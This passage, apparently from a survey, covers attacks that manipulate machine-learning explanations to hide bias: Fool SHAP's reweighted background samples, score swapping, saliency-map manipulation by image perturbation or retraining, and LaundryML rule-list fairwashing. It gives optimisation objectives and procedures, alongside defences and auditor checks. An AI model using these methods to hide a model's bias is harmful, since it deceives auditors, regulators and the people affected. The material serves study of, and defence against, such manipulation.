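Real data seldom offer such a clean swap, so the company has to search for a compromise. It draws the sample from the worse-off group honestly. Then, for each person $j$ in the better-off group, it works out $c_j$, the average attribution that the sensitive feature gets when SHAP compares the sampled worse-off people with that one person. If the company gives each person a weight $\omega_j$, meaning a chance of selection, the attribution in a large sample approaches the weighted average of the $c_j$. An honest sample gives everyone the same weight. The company looks for weights that solve

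$$\min_{\omega}\;\beta\sum_j \omega_j c_j+\lambda\,\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{B},\mathcal{B}_\omega)$$

where $\beta$ is the sign of the honest attribution, so that lowering the first term moves the attribution towards zero. $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs on the original background and on the reweighted one. It treats the two sets of outputs as heaps of earth and measures the least work, amount times distance, needed to reshape one heap into the other. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the company cares about this distance. A high value keeps the weights almost equal, and a low value lets the company drop more of the people who would expose its model.

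The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Solve for the weights at a range of values of $\lambda$, from high to low.
2. At each value, draw 100 samples with those weights and run the auditor's own statistical tests on them.
3. Keep the weights that give the smallest attribution while setting off the tests rarely enough. In one published example, the limit was 10% of the draws.
4. Draw a final sample with those weights and send it to the auditor.

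Every record in the sample is real, and an auditor who runs the standard SHAP software on it will get the figure the company reported. The idea comes from *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), in which Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara selected records to make the gap between groups look small. Laberge and colleagues leave the gap unchanged and change the explanation for it.

### Results on four datasets

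Laberge and colleagues trained neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (another method that combines many decision trees) on four public datasets. They ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 people or communities from each group. The gap in the table is the difference between the model's average outputs for the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Gap between groups | Median cut in its attribution |
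|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,150 defendants) | Race | 0.11 to 0.12 | about 90% |
| Marketing (41,175 bank customers) | Aged 30 to 60, or not | 0.10 to 0.11 | about 90% |
| Adult Income (48,842 people) | Gender | 0.19 to 0.20 | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | At least 90% white, or not | 0.50 to 0.54 | about 50% |

Results varied between models, and the best attack on the last two datasets also reached 90%. In one example from Adult Income, gender fell from the input that counted most against women to sixth place. Halving a very large attribution may not be enough to get a company through an audit, but a 90% cut would leave little for an auditor to object to.

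Two simpler methods did worse. One repeatedly draws genuine random samples and keeps the one that gives the lowest attribution. It reduced the attribution less in the same running time, because averages over 200 people from each group vary little between random samples. The other, a genetic algorithm, mixes and alters background records over many rounds. It produces unrealistic records, and the auditor's tests soon detected it on Marketing and on Communities and Crime. It was harder to detect on Adult Income, but after two and a half hours it had cut the attribution by only about 15%.

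The auditor consistently failed to detect Fool SHAP. For each group, the auditor ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest difference between two distributions, and a Wald test, which compares the sample's average output with the whole group's. With honest samples, these tests raised a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, as intended. The company unsurprisingly passed them, because it had already run the same tests itself and discarded any weights that triggered them too often. The experiments do show how far it could shrink the attribution under that constraint.

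The auditor could also have used a stronger test. Although the auditor held the full list, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the company's 200 outputs with a fresh random sample of 200. By the usual formula, the share of people below some output can differ by almost 16 percentage points between two samples of that size before the test flags a difference. Comparing the company's sample directly with the full list would lower the limit to about 11 points. This would leave the company less room to manipulate its sample, but it wouldn't help in a case like the hiring example, where the outputs match perfectly.

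### Where the attack stops working

The gap between the groups stays visible throughout, so Fool SHAP helps a company only if its auditor accepts a good explanation as an excuse for the gap. A regulator who sets a limit on the gap itself could ignore the SHAP figures. The attributions must still add up to the gap in the sample, so whatever the company takes off the sensitive feature has to reappear under other inputs, and the auditor should check which ones grew.

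Some of a model's other inputs may be stand-ins for the sensitive feature. The main method hides one feature at a time, but the Adult Income data also include marital status and family relationship, with values such as "wife" that reveal a person's gender. Laberge and colleagues tried to hide gender and both stand-ins at once on a few tree-based models. Two of the attributions shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. They describe these results as preliminary, but an auditor who checks stand-ins as well as the sensitive feature seems to have a better chance of detecting the manipulation.

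The attack also applies only to interventional Shapley values, which mix one person's details with other people's. Most of the SHAP library uses this kind. Observational Shapley values fill in typical values instead, and Laberge and colleagues left them for future work. Switching to them would not necessarily help this auditor. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that interventional values describe what the model does, while observational values describe what the data contain, and that the choice depends on the purpose. Since observational values also reflect correlations, they could show race as a factor even if the company truthfully said its model used only income.

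The audit's most obvious weakness is that the auditor tests only outputs. *RelShap* (2026), which presents a variant of SHAP, treats the choice of background data as unimportant so long as the data follow the same distribution as the model's training data. It cites Fool SHAP for what can happen when they don't. In the hiring example, the outputs follow the same distribution but the heights don't. Checking the inputs requires other data to compare them with, so in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) assign the check to a supervisory authority with access to the company's full dataset.

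Even without the full dataset, the auditor could choose which records to examine. The auditor already has an output for every person, so they could pick 200 people from each group at random, ask for their records, and run each record through the model to check that it gives the listed output. The company would share the same number of private records. It could still send a false record that gives the right output, but that would be forging evidence, which is riskier than selecting it.

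A second sample is also useful, although a different result doesn't prove fraud. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and people with different random backgrounds of 100 records. For one refused loan applicant, two runs gave completely different inputs as the three most important, although the model was confident in its decision both times. Both runs could be right, since each used a different background. Averages over whole groups should be steadier than explanations for one person, and Laberge and colleagues derive a formula for their margin of error. If the company's figure fell far outside the margin around a figure from a random sample, the auditor would have good reason to ask how the company chose its records.

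*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, with information about its stability and instructions on what a reader can conclude from it. For SHAP, the paper suggests showing several explanations so that readers can see how much they vary. This should help when a provider is careless, but a dishonest provider could fill in the card using the same selected records.

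Even if someone else selects the records, the company still controls how the data is encoded. Hwang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on age ranges, note that rules might forbid biased sampling because it is an explicit manipulation, unlike routine regrouping. They also found that putting white people in one category with Black people, or with Asian people, could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. An auditor who picks records at random would still get this result if the company had already merged the categories.

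### Swapping scores between people

In *The Unseen Hand* (June 2026), Khan and Khan described "targeted identity re-association attacks." These attacks change which person gets which score and leave the background data alone. The attacker could be a firm that distributes someone else's model, or anyone who controls the software that logs or reports its scores. Unlike the company in Fool SHAP, this attacker needs only the scores and each person's sensitive feature, not the full records.

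The simpler version sorts everyone by score and works down the list. Wherever a woman is directly above a man, it swaps their scores with a set probability, such as 25%. For example, a woman with 0.81 and a man with 0.80 would trade scores. After five or ten passes, these small swaps add up to a large shift. The other version swaps a woman with a randomly chosen man a few places below her.

Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, had already explained why Shapley values can miss such exchanges. The value function averages the model's outputs over a batch of cases, and an average doesn't depend on who has which score:

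$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y'_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i=0$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the scores before and after the exchange, $N$ is the number of scores, and $j$ is the sensitive feature that determines who changes places. In practice, SHAP software only estimates Shapley values, and its estimates often exposed Yuan and Dasgupta's cruder attack, which moved every man above every woman. On German Credit, gender ranked first in 67.1% of explanations. When they limited the attack to the top 15% of the list, that share fell to 1.7%, although gender still ranked second in another 25.8%. Their attack also made the model's group fairness scores visibly worse.

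Khan and Khan tried to improve the fairness scores and the SHAP result together. They tested logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and neural networks on data from 520 diabetes patients and 1,000 German loan applicants, and kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. The table shows the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions under their best and worst settings.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after, best setting | Gap after, worst setting |
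|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.09 | ±0.01 | 0.08 |
| German Credit, neural network | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

In the best diabetes result, the ratio of the two groups' rates fell from 2.40 to 0.99, making the rates almost equal. A slightly weaker setting gave a gap of 0.04 and a ratio of 1.08. Khan and Khan report that the SHAP value of the sensitive feature was "effectively zero" after the attack, but they show this only for the diabetes data.

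They also write that the attacks consistently moved the fairness measures towards their ideal values, but the last row of the table contradicts this. With the neural network on German Credit, the gap grew in five of six settings, probably because the published procedure only moves women down the list and men up. That can close a gap when women start with the higher rate, but it widens the gap when they start with the lower one. An attacker could easily reverse the direction, though the paper doesn't test this.

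The exchanges also change other measures of fairness. In the diabetes test where they brought the gap to −0.01, the average odds difference, which compares the two groups' true and false positive rates, went from 0.03 to −0.26. An auditor who knew the patients' real diagnoses and calculated both measures would have seen the average odds difference get much worse as the gap improved.

A person's score after the exchange also depends on who else is in the batch. Yuan and Dasgupta acknowledge that consistency checks could expose their shuffling, and that an explanation method that sent cases one at a time would force the attacker to remember earlier answers. The same should apply to the 2026 attacks, for which Khan and Khan tested no defences. An auditor with direct access to the model could submit the same applicant alone and then in a batch, and compare the two scores. If the attacker alters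 only the scores in a report, the auditor could instead compare those scores with the decisions people actually received.

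## Image heat maps redrawn while the prediction stays the same

The attacks on LIME and SHAP exploit the extra cases those methods need. The simplest saliency map needs no extra cases, because it is the slope of the network's score with respect to each pixel. An attacker can still change the map, either by altering the image by amounts too small to see or by retraining the network. Both attacks leave the predicted label unchanged, so a doctor who checks only the diagnosis would not notice them.

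### Altering the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks that change the heat map by altering the image. They worry that a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy may sample the wrong spot if someone has moved the bright region, even though the network correctly classifies the tumour as malignant.

Their attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that solves

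$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, $D$ measures how much two maps differ, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel. A typical limit was 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker finds the tiny change to each pixel that would alter the map most, makes it, and repeats this 300 times without exceeding the limit. Among the versions that still get the original label, the attacker keeps the one whose map has changed most.

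Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 photos that a network had classified correctly. They attacked the plain slope map and two more elaborate ones. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a neutral reference image to the real one, and DeepLIFT passes the score back through the network layer by layer, relative to a reference. In one photo of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it, while the label stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

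Even when the team changed the pixels at random, raising or lowering each by 8, the old and new maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 brightest pixels on average. But the overall shape of the maps stayed about the same, so a reviewer would probably still look at the right part of the picture. Moving the bright region somewhere else takes a deliberate attack.

The same approach works on some methods that explain a prediction by listing the training images that influenced it most. Ghorbani and colleagues altered 200 photos of roses and sunflowers, and on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. In one case, the network correctly identified a sunflower with more confidence than before, while the images given as the explanation changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

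Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker full control over what the new map shows. The attacker picks a target map $h^t$ and adjusts the altered image $x_{adv}$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\big\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the saliency map and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps the output where it was, and $\gamma$ sets how much that matters. Since $g$ includes the probabilities of all the classes, a confidence score displayed next to the map would stay about the same too.

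Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six kinds of heat map on 100 images each. In the paper's opening example, the new map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photo of a dog gets the heat map of a cat. The predicted label never changed, the median change in the output was about 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled the target maps. Results were comparable on three other network designs.

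### Why the map can move when the output doesn't

A small function with two inputs shows how this is possible:

$$f(x,y)=x+e\sin\!\left(\frac{y}{e^2}\right),\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=1,\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}=\frac{1}{e}\cos\!\left(\frac{y}{e^2}\right)$$

With $e=0.01$, the second term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so for practical purposes the function is just $x$. But at $y=0$ the function's slope in $y$ is 100, so a saliency map would show $y$ as a hundred times as important as $x$. If $y$ rises by 0.00016, that slope drops to about zero and the map shows $y$ as irrelevant, although the output has changed by only 0.01. A smaller $e$ makes the contrast greater.

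Both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a saliency map accurately measures the network's sensitivity at one exact image, and that the fragility lies in the network. But a reviewer usually wants to know which parts of the picture matter for this image and for others that look the same, and the sensitivity at a single image doesn't show that.

Many image networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. A network of ReLUs behaves like a surface of flat pieces that meet at creases. Sarpong and Commey write that crossing a crease barely changes the prediction but makes the slope jump to a new value. The slope is constant within each flat piece, which is an obstacle for attackers because they need to calculate how the map responds to small changes. Both teams got around this by rounding off the creases while they calculated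 the attack, and the finished images still fooled the original network.

The number of pixels matters too. A linear model is immune to these attacks because its slope is the same everywhere, but in a curved model, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the map if they all push in the same direction. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the small images in CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than the larger ones in ImageNet.

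The images that get the same score form a surface. The slope of the score at any image points straight out of this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill runs at right angles to a contour line. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score constant and can turn the slope only where the surface bends. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the slope's direction can change by at most the sharpest curvature in the area multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. An ordinary ReLU network's surface has creases, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives it no protection. Rounding off the creases makes the curvature finite, and gentler rounding further limits how much an attacker can change the heat map.

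### Smoothing the map

One defence follows from this bound. The reviewer computes the map on a copy of the network with rounded creases, while the original still makes the prediction. A second defence, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many versions of the image, each with random noise added.

In the example above, averaging over noise in $y$ with a standard deviation of 0.001 cuts the slope of 100 to almost zero, and the map correctly shows that only $x$ matters. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the slope in $y$ can still reach 61. Averaging works only if the noise is wide compared with the ripples, and nobody knows in advance how wide the ripples in a real network are. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of noise level as a trade-off, since more noise makes the map steadier but less informative about the particular image.

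In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed map, but this was much less effective than attacking an ordinary map. Rounding the creases needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

Smoothing also changes which model the map describes. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) proved that a SmoothGrad map is exactly the ordinary saliency map of a different model, whose outputs are a blurred version of the original's. The reviewer therefore gets an accurate explanation of a model that didn't make the decision. This is harmless if the blur removes only meaningless fluctuations, but it could hide the influence of fine detail that the real network uses.

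Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on how quickly a SmoothGrad map can change from one image to the next. Doubling the noise cuts this limit to a quarter. They attacked maps for 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet. Smoothed maps resisted the attacks better than maps made from plain slopes or integrated gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet, though no single kind of smoothing was best throughout.

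A provider that wants stable maps can instead train the network to have a less curved surface. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for sharp curvature to the training objective. On CIFAR-10, this made every kind of map they tested more stable with little loss of accuracy. An older training method gave the most stable maps but took longer and reduced accuracy more. Because the provider has to train the network in both cases, these methods can protect against outsiders who alter images but not against the provider itself.

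Switching from one unsmoothed map to another offers little protection. Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photos to attack the plain saliency map, and the integrated gradients maps of the same photos also changed substantially. Smoothed maps changed less. An attacker may therefore not need to know which kind of map a hospital uses, and can prepare the attack on the one that takes the least computation.

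### Retraining the network

A provider doesn't have to touch the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that an income-prediction model is biased and, instead of fixing it, retrains it so that its explanations look clean. The retraining minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F,\qquad\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h(x_i)-m\big\|^2$$

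where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, $h(x_i)$ is the map for training image $i$, $n$ is the number of images and $d$ the number of values in a map. The mask $m$ is 1 where the developer wants the map to be bright and 0 elsewhere. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a misleading map.

Heo and colleagues tried this on census data. Before retraining, the explanation gave race and sex high importance. They then retrained the model with the mask set to zero for both inputs. Its accuracy stayed essentially the same, but the explanation no longer revealed the bias.

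They then retrained three well-known image networks. Their main targets were Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map by combining slopes with the activity of a late layer. LRP passes the score backwards and divides it among the units that contributed. The table gives the share of 10,000 new photos on which retraining changed the Grad-CAM map as intended, judged by thresholds the team set.

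| Change to the Grad-CAM map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright region moved to the edge of the picture | 89% | 97% | 82% |
| Brightest pixels dimmed | 96% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Centre of the bright region shifted | 81% | 67% | 73% |

Results for LRP varied more, from 27% to 99.9%. The retrained networks lost 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. An auditor might notice a loss of 3 points, but only if they had also tested the original network.

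Making a map highlight a specific wrong object was harder. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps of the two objects in composite pictures of an elephant and a fire engine. They succeeded in about 95% of 200 pictures with VGG19 and LRP, but almost always failed with DenseNet121.

Retraining could have changed what the network relies on, which would make the new maps accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this for one of the DenseNet121 models. They gradually damaged pictures, starting with the regions that a map marked as most important, and recorded how fast the score fell. When they followed the original network's map, the scores of the original and retrained networks fell almost identically, so the retrained network still relied on much the same regions. When they followed the new map, the scores fell more slowly than under random damage.

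An auditor could test a heat map by damaging the parts of the picture it marks as bright and checking whether the score changes. This requires only the provider's map and the ability to query the network. If the score barely changes, the map is wrong. A provider could prepare for the test, however, because a network might learn to recognise pictures with missing patches, which are as artificial as the altered copies that LIME makes.

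Comparing several kinds of heat map would catch some retrained networks. When Heo and colleagues retrained ResNet50 to move its Grad-CAM maps to the edge of the picture, the change fooled LRP on fewer than 1% of photos and simple gradient maps on none. But retraining to fool LRP also fooled simple gradient maps on 81% of photos and Grad-CAM on 42%. SmoothGrad was harder to fool than simple gradient maps. The team could get convincingly misleading SmoothGrad maps from VGG19 only by letting its top-five accuracy fall by about 10 percentage points, a drop most auditors would notice.

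*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes a manipulation that accuracy tests on real data cannot detect, because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in real records, and a model's output is $a$. The provider adds $100(a-b)$ to the output. This term is zero on every real record, so the predictions stay the same, but the output's slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ change from 1 and 0 to 101 and −100.

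The proposed remedy keeps only the part of the slope that runs along the real data. Here, that means replacing both slopes with their average, which is 0.5 before and after the manipulation. The attack then has no effect, but the map also loses information, because a model that used only $b$ would get the same two values. If $a$ were race and $b$ a perfect stand-in for it, the auditor could not tell which one the model used. The remedy also requires an estimate of where the real data lie, which the paper acknowledges is resource-intensive and difficult for large images such as those in ImageNet. The paper concludes that widely used explanation methods do not prove that a system decides fairly.

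### An attack that needs only queries

The image attacks of 2017 and 2019 require the network's weights, which an outsider seldom has. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that requires only the predictions and heat maps that the system returns, plus a collection of other images.

Suppose the system classifies a photo as a dog, with cat as its second choice. The attacker finds a photo that the system very confidently classifies as a cat and requests its heat map. The attacker then takes the pixels that count most towards "cat" and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog photo. This takes one blending step, without repeated optimisation.

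Pesce and colleagues tested this on photos from 500 ImageNet classes, using an older network (ResNet-18) and a newer Vision Transformer (ViT-B16). They also added random noise for comparison. The table shows how much the maps changed when the attacker blended in the top 10% of the favourable pixels at a strength of 6%. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that estimates Shapley values.

| Network and map | Change from the attack | Change from random noise |
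|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% | 56% |
| ViT-B16, plain slope | 75% | 41% |
| ResNet-18, plain slope | 61% | 52% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% |

Each percentage is the total difference between the two maps divided by the total strength of the original. Two equally strong maps with no bright pixels in common would differ by 200%. The attack changed the network's confidence by about 2 percentage points on average.

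The attack changed the map roughly twice as much as noise did on the Vision Transformer, but added little on ResNet-18. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms noise of the same strength. But in their DeepLIFT SHAP results on ResNet-18, noise changed the map more at every strength they tried when the attack was subtlest, blending in only 1% or 5% of the pixels. Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' attacker, this one also can't choose where the bright region ends up, so a hospital would be more likely to get a confusing map than one that convincingly points to the wrong organ. Pesce and colleagues tested three unsmoothed maps, so their results don't show how well smoothing would work against this attack.

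The three kinds of attack suit different people.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What else the attacker needs | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image, with the network's weights | The image on its way to the network | A copy of the network | One image at a time |
| Altered image, with queries only | The image on its way to the network | Predictions and maps for other images | One image at a time |
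| Retrained network | The network | Training data and computing time | Every image |

Some attackers control the image but not the network, such as a person who submits a photo with an insurance claim or an intruder in the system that carries scans from a hospital's scanner to the network. The hospital could detect the intruder's changes by having the scanner record a checksum, a short code that changes if any pixel does. A checksum wouldn't help against the claimant, who can alter the photo before anyone records one. It also wouldn't help against a provider that retrained the network, because the images are genuine and anyone who computes the ordinary map will get the misleading result.

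### Clinicians who saw accurate maps of a biased model

Redrawing a heat map is useful only if reviewers would otherwise use it to spot bad predictions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, tested whether clinicians do this in a randomised trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

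The participants first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased one made them for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

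Nobody had tampered with the heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. A participant who understood the map had good reason to ignore the prediction.

Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with AI, in percentage points.

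| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| The standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| The biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss that the biased models caused, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but even a 7.2-point gain would have offset less than two thirds of the loss.

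The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The trial suggests that clinicians can't be relied on to catch a biased model this way, even when the explanation is accurate. It also suggests that someone who wanted to mislead clinicians would often gain little by redrawing the maps, because the biased predictions do most of the harm without tampering. However, an auditor who examines hundreds of maps to see whether a pneumonia model relies on bones might well find the bias, and would lose that chance if the network had been retrained to redraw its maps.

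The students who spotted the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf test did much better than the clinicians, but they had studied machine learning, the experimenters had asked them to judge the classifier, and snow is easy to recognise. The clinicians were judging patients and had to work out for themselves why a pneumonia model would highlight a collarbone. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

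Newer studies of clinicians have mostly used ordinary models, and they also find that explanations add little to accuracy. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. SmoothGrad is one of the better defences against tampering, so even a map that is fairly hard to manipulate can add little to a reader's accuracy.

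*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar result for ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when explanations were added, but the second drop was again not statistically significant. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

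There is weak evidence that explanations can make people more sceptical of wrong predictions. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested a system that recognises genetic syndromes from photos of faces. Wrong predictions led some participants to abandon a correct answer. On average, though, a wrong prediction lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 when they could see which areas the system had relied on, and by 0.056 when they couldn't. The margins of error were large, and the explanations also made people more confident when the prediction was right. If this effect is real, an attacker would have a reason to redraw the map, because people would doubt a wrong prediction less if the highlighted areas looked plausible.

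## Rule summaries that leave out race, and the law students who trusted them

Someone deciding whether a court or a bank should adopt a model needs a view of the whole model, and may get a short list of if-then rules that imitates it. A provider that writes the rules can mislead the reader by choosing a list that leaves out race, without changing the model, the cases or the background data.

### Perfect agreement, wrong feature

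Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove with a two-feature example that a summary can agree with a model in every case and still name the wrong feature. Reviewers want the model to use the first feature, $x_1$, and forbid it to use the second, $x_2$. In the data, the two are always equal. The model $B$ and its summary $E$ are

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_1\ge 0]$$

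where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since $x_1=x_2$ for everyone, $B$ and $E$ always give the same answer, and the summary's fidelity is a perfect 1. But the model uses only the forbidden feature, and the summary names only the approved one.

No test on real cases can reveal the difference. An auditor who can query the model could invent a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, for which the model outputs 0 and the summary gives 1. But a provider could prepare for such a query, because the detector in the 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP learned to recognise this kind of impossible case.

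Real features seldom match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version for imperfect stand-ins. If $E_+$ is the best summary that avoids the forbidden features and uses the approved ones, then

$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Here $L$ is the share of cases on which two models disagree, and $E$ is now the best summary of $B$ with no restrictions. The term $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between $B$ and the best model of any kind that follows the reviewers' wishes. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost when a readable summary of that permitted model has to follow them too. If the three quantities are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the acceptable-looking summary disagrees with the model on at most 5.5% of cases. ($\epsilon_R$ counts twice because the proof swaps $B$ for the permitted model and later swaps it back.)

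How much a provider can mislead therefore depends mostly on $\epsilon_R$, which is small when a model can predict a person's race from the other features.

### Generating many rule lists and showing one

A summary that leaves out race can still reproduce the unequal results. Suppose a rule list agrees with a model on 98% of people, who are split into two groups of equal size. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions under the list must then be within 4 percentage points of the gap under the model. If the model's gap is large, a reader who ran the rules on real applicants would still find most of it.

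When Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the idea of fairwashing in 2019, they tried to shrink the gap itself. In their main scenario, a group of people complains of unfair decisions, and the company has to explain those decisions with a single rule list. Their program, LaundryML, needs only the complainants' data and the model's answers. It looks for the rule list that minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{misc}+\beta\,\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

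where misc is the share of complainants for whom the list and the model disagree, unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable answers under the list, and $K$ is the number of rules. A higher $\lambda$ keeps the list shorter, and a higher $\beta$ gives up more agreement for a fairer appearance.

Once LaundryML finds the best list, it bans one of its conditions and searches again. Repeating this produces a varied collection of lists. The team generated 50 lists at each of 12 settings for each dataset. They kept those with no more than half the model's unfairness, then picked the one with the highest fidelity.

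| Dataset and groups | Gap in the model's decisions | Gap in the chosen list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The Adult Income list would be hard to dismiss, but the COMPAS list gives a different result from the model for one defendant in four. Many complainants could discover this by applying the rules to their own cases and getting the opposite of the decision they received.

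The team also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence, on the models and the chosen rule lists. Gender ranked second in the Adult Income model and last in its rule list. On COMPAS, race fell from fifth in the model to thirteenth in the list. An auditor who ran FairML on the model would get the original ranking, so this result matters only when the company offers the rule list in place of the model.

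Explaining one decision at a time is easier for the company, because the list has to agree with the model only about the person who complained, while looking fair among similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women in the Adult Income data who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose neighbourhood showed a gap of more than 0.05. At the highest $\beta$, they found a list with no gap for every woman. For 285 Black defendants in COMPAS, they could always at least halve the gap. Complainants might notice that the company had given them different rules for the same model, but only if they compared notes.

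### New people and updated models

In the 2019 tests, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the complaining group, because LaundryML had tailored the list to that group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested two checks an auditor might use and found neither reliable. The first, suggested by that difference in fidelity, is to try the rules on people the company did not know about. The second is to wait for the company to update its model and see whether the old summary still fits.

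They used four datasets, four kinds of model and three kinds of summary, and measured unfairness in four ways. When the summary was a logistic regression with at most half the model's unfairness, its fidelity was above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit, a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers. The Default Credit figure is less alarming than it looks, because the models there had gaps of 0.04 or less on every measure and so had little unfairness to hide.

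The summaries kept about the same fidelity and unfairness on people the company had not seen. Only a fraction lost enough fidelity to arouse suspicion. The summaries also carried over to other models in many of the combinations tested. In one Adult Income example, a summary that matched a neural network on 95% of people matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. This is not very surprising, since models trained on the same data tend to agree, but it means a company could keep using an old fairwashed summary after replacing its model.

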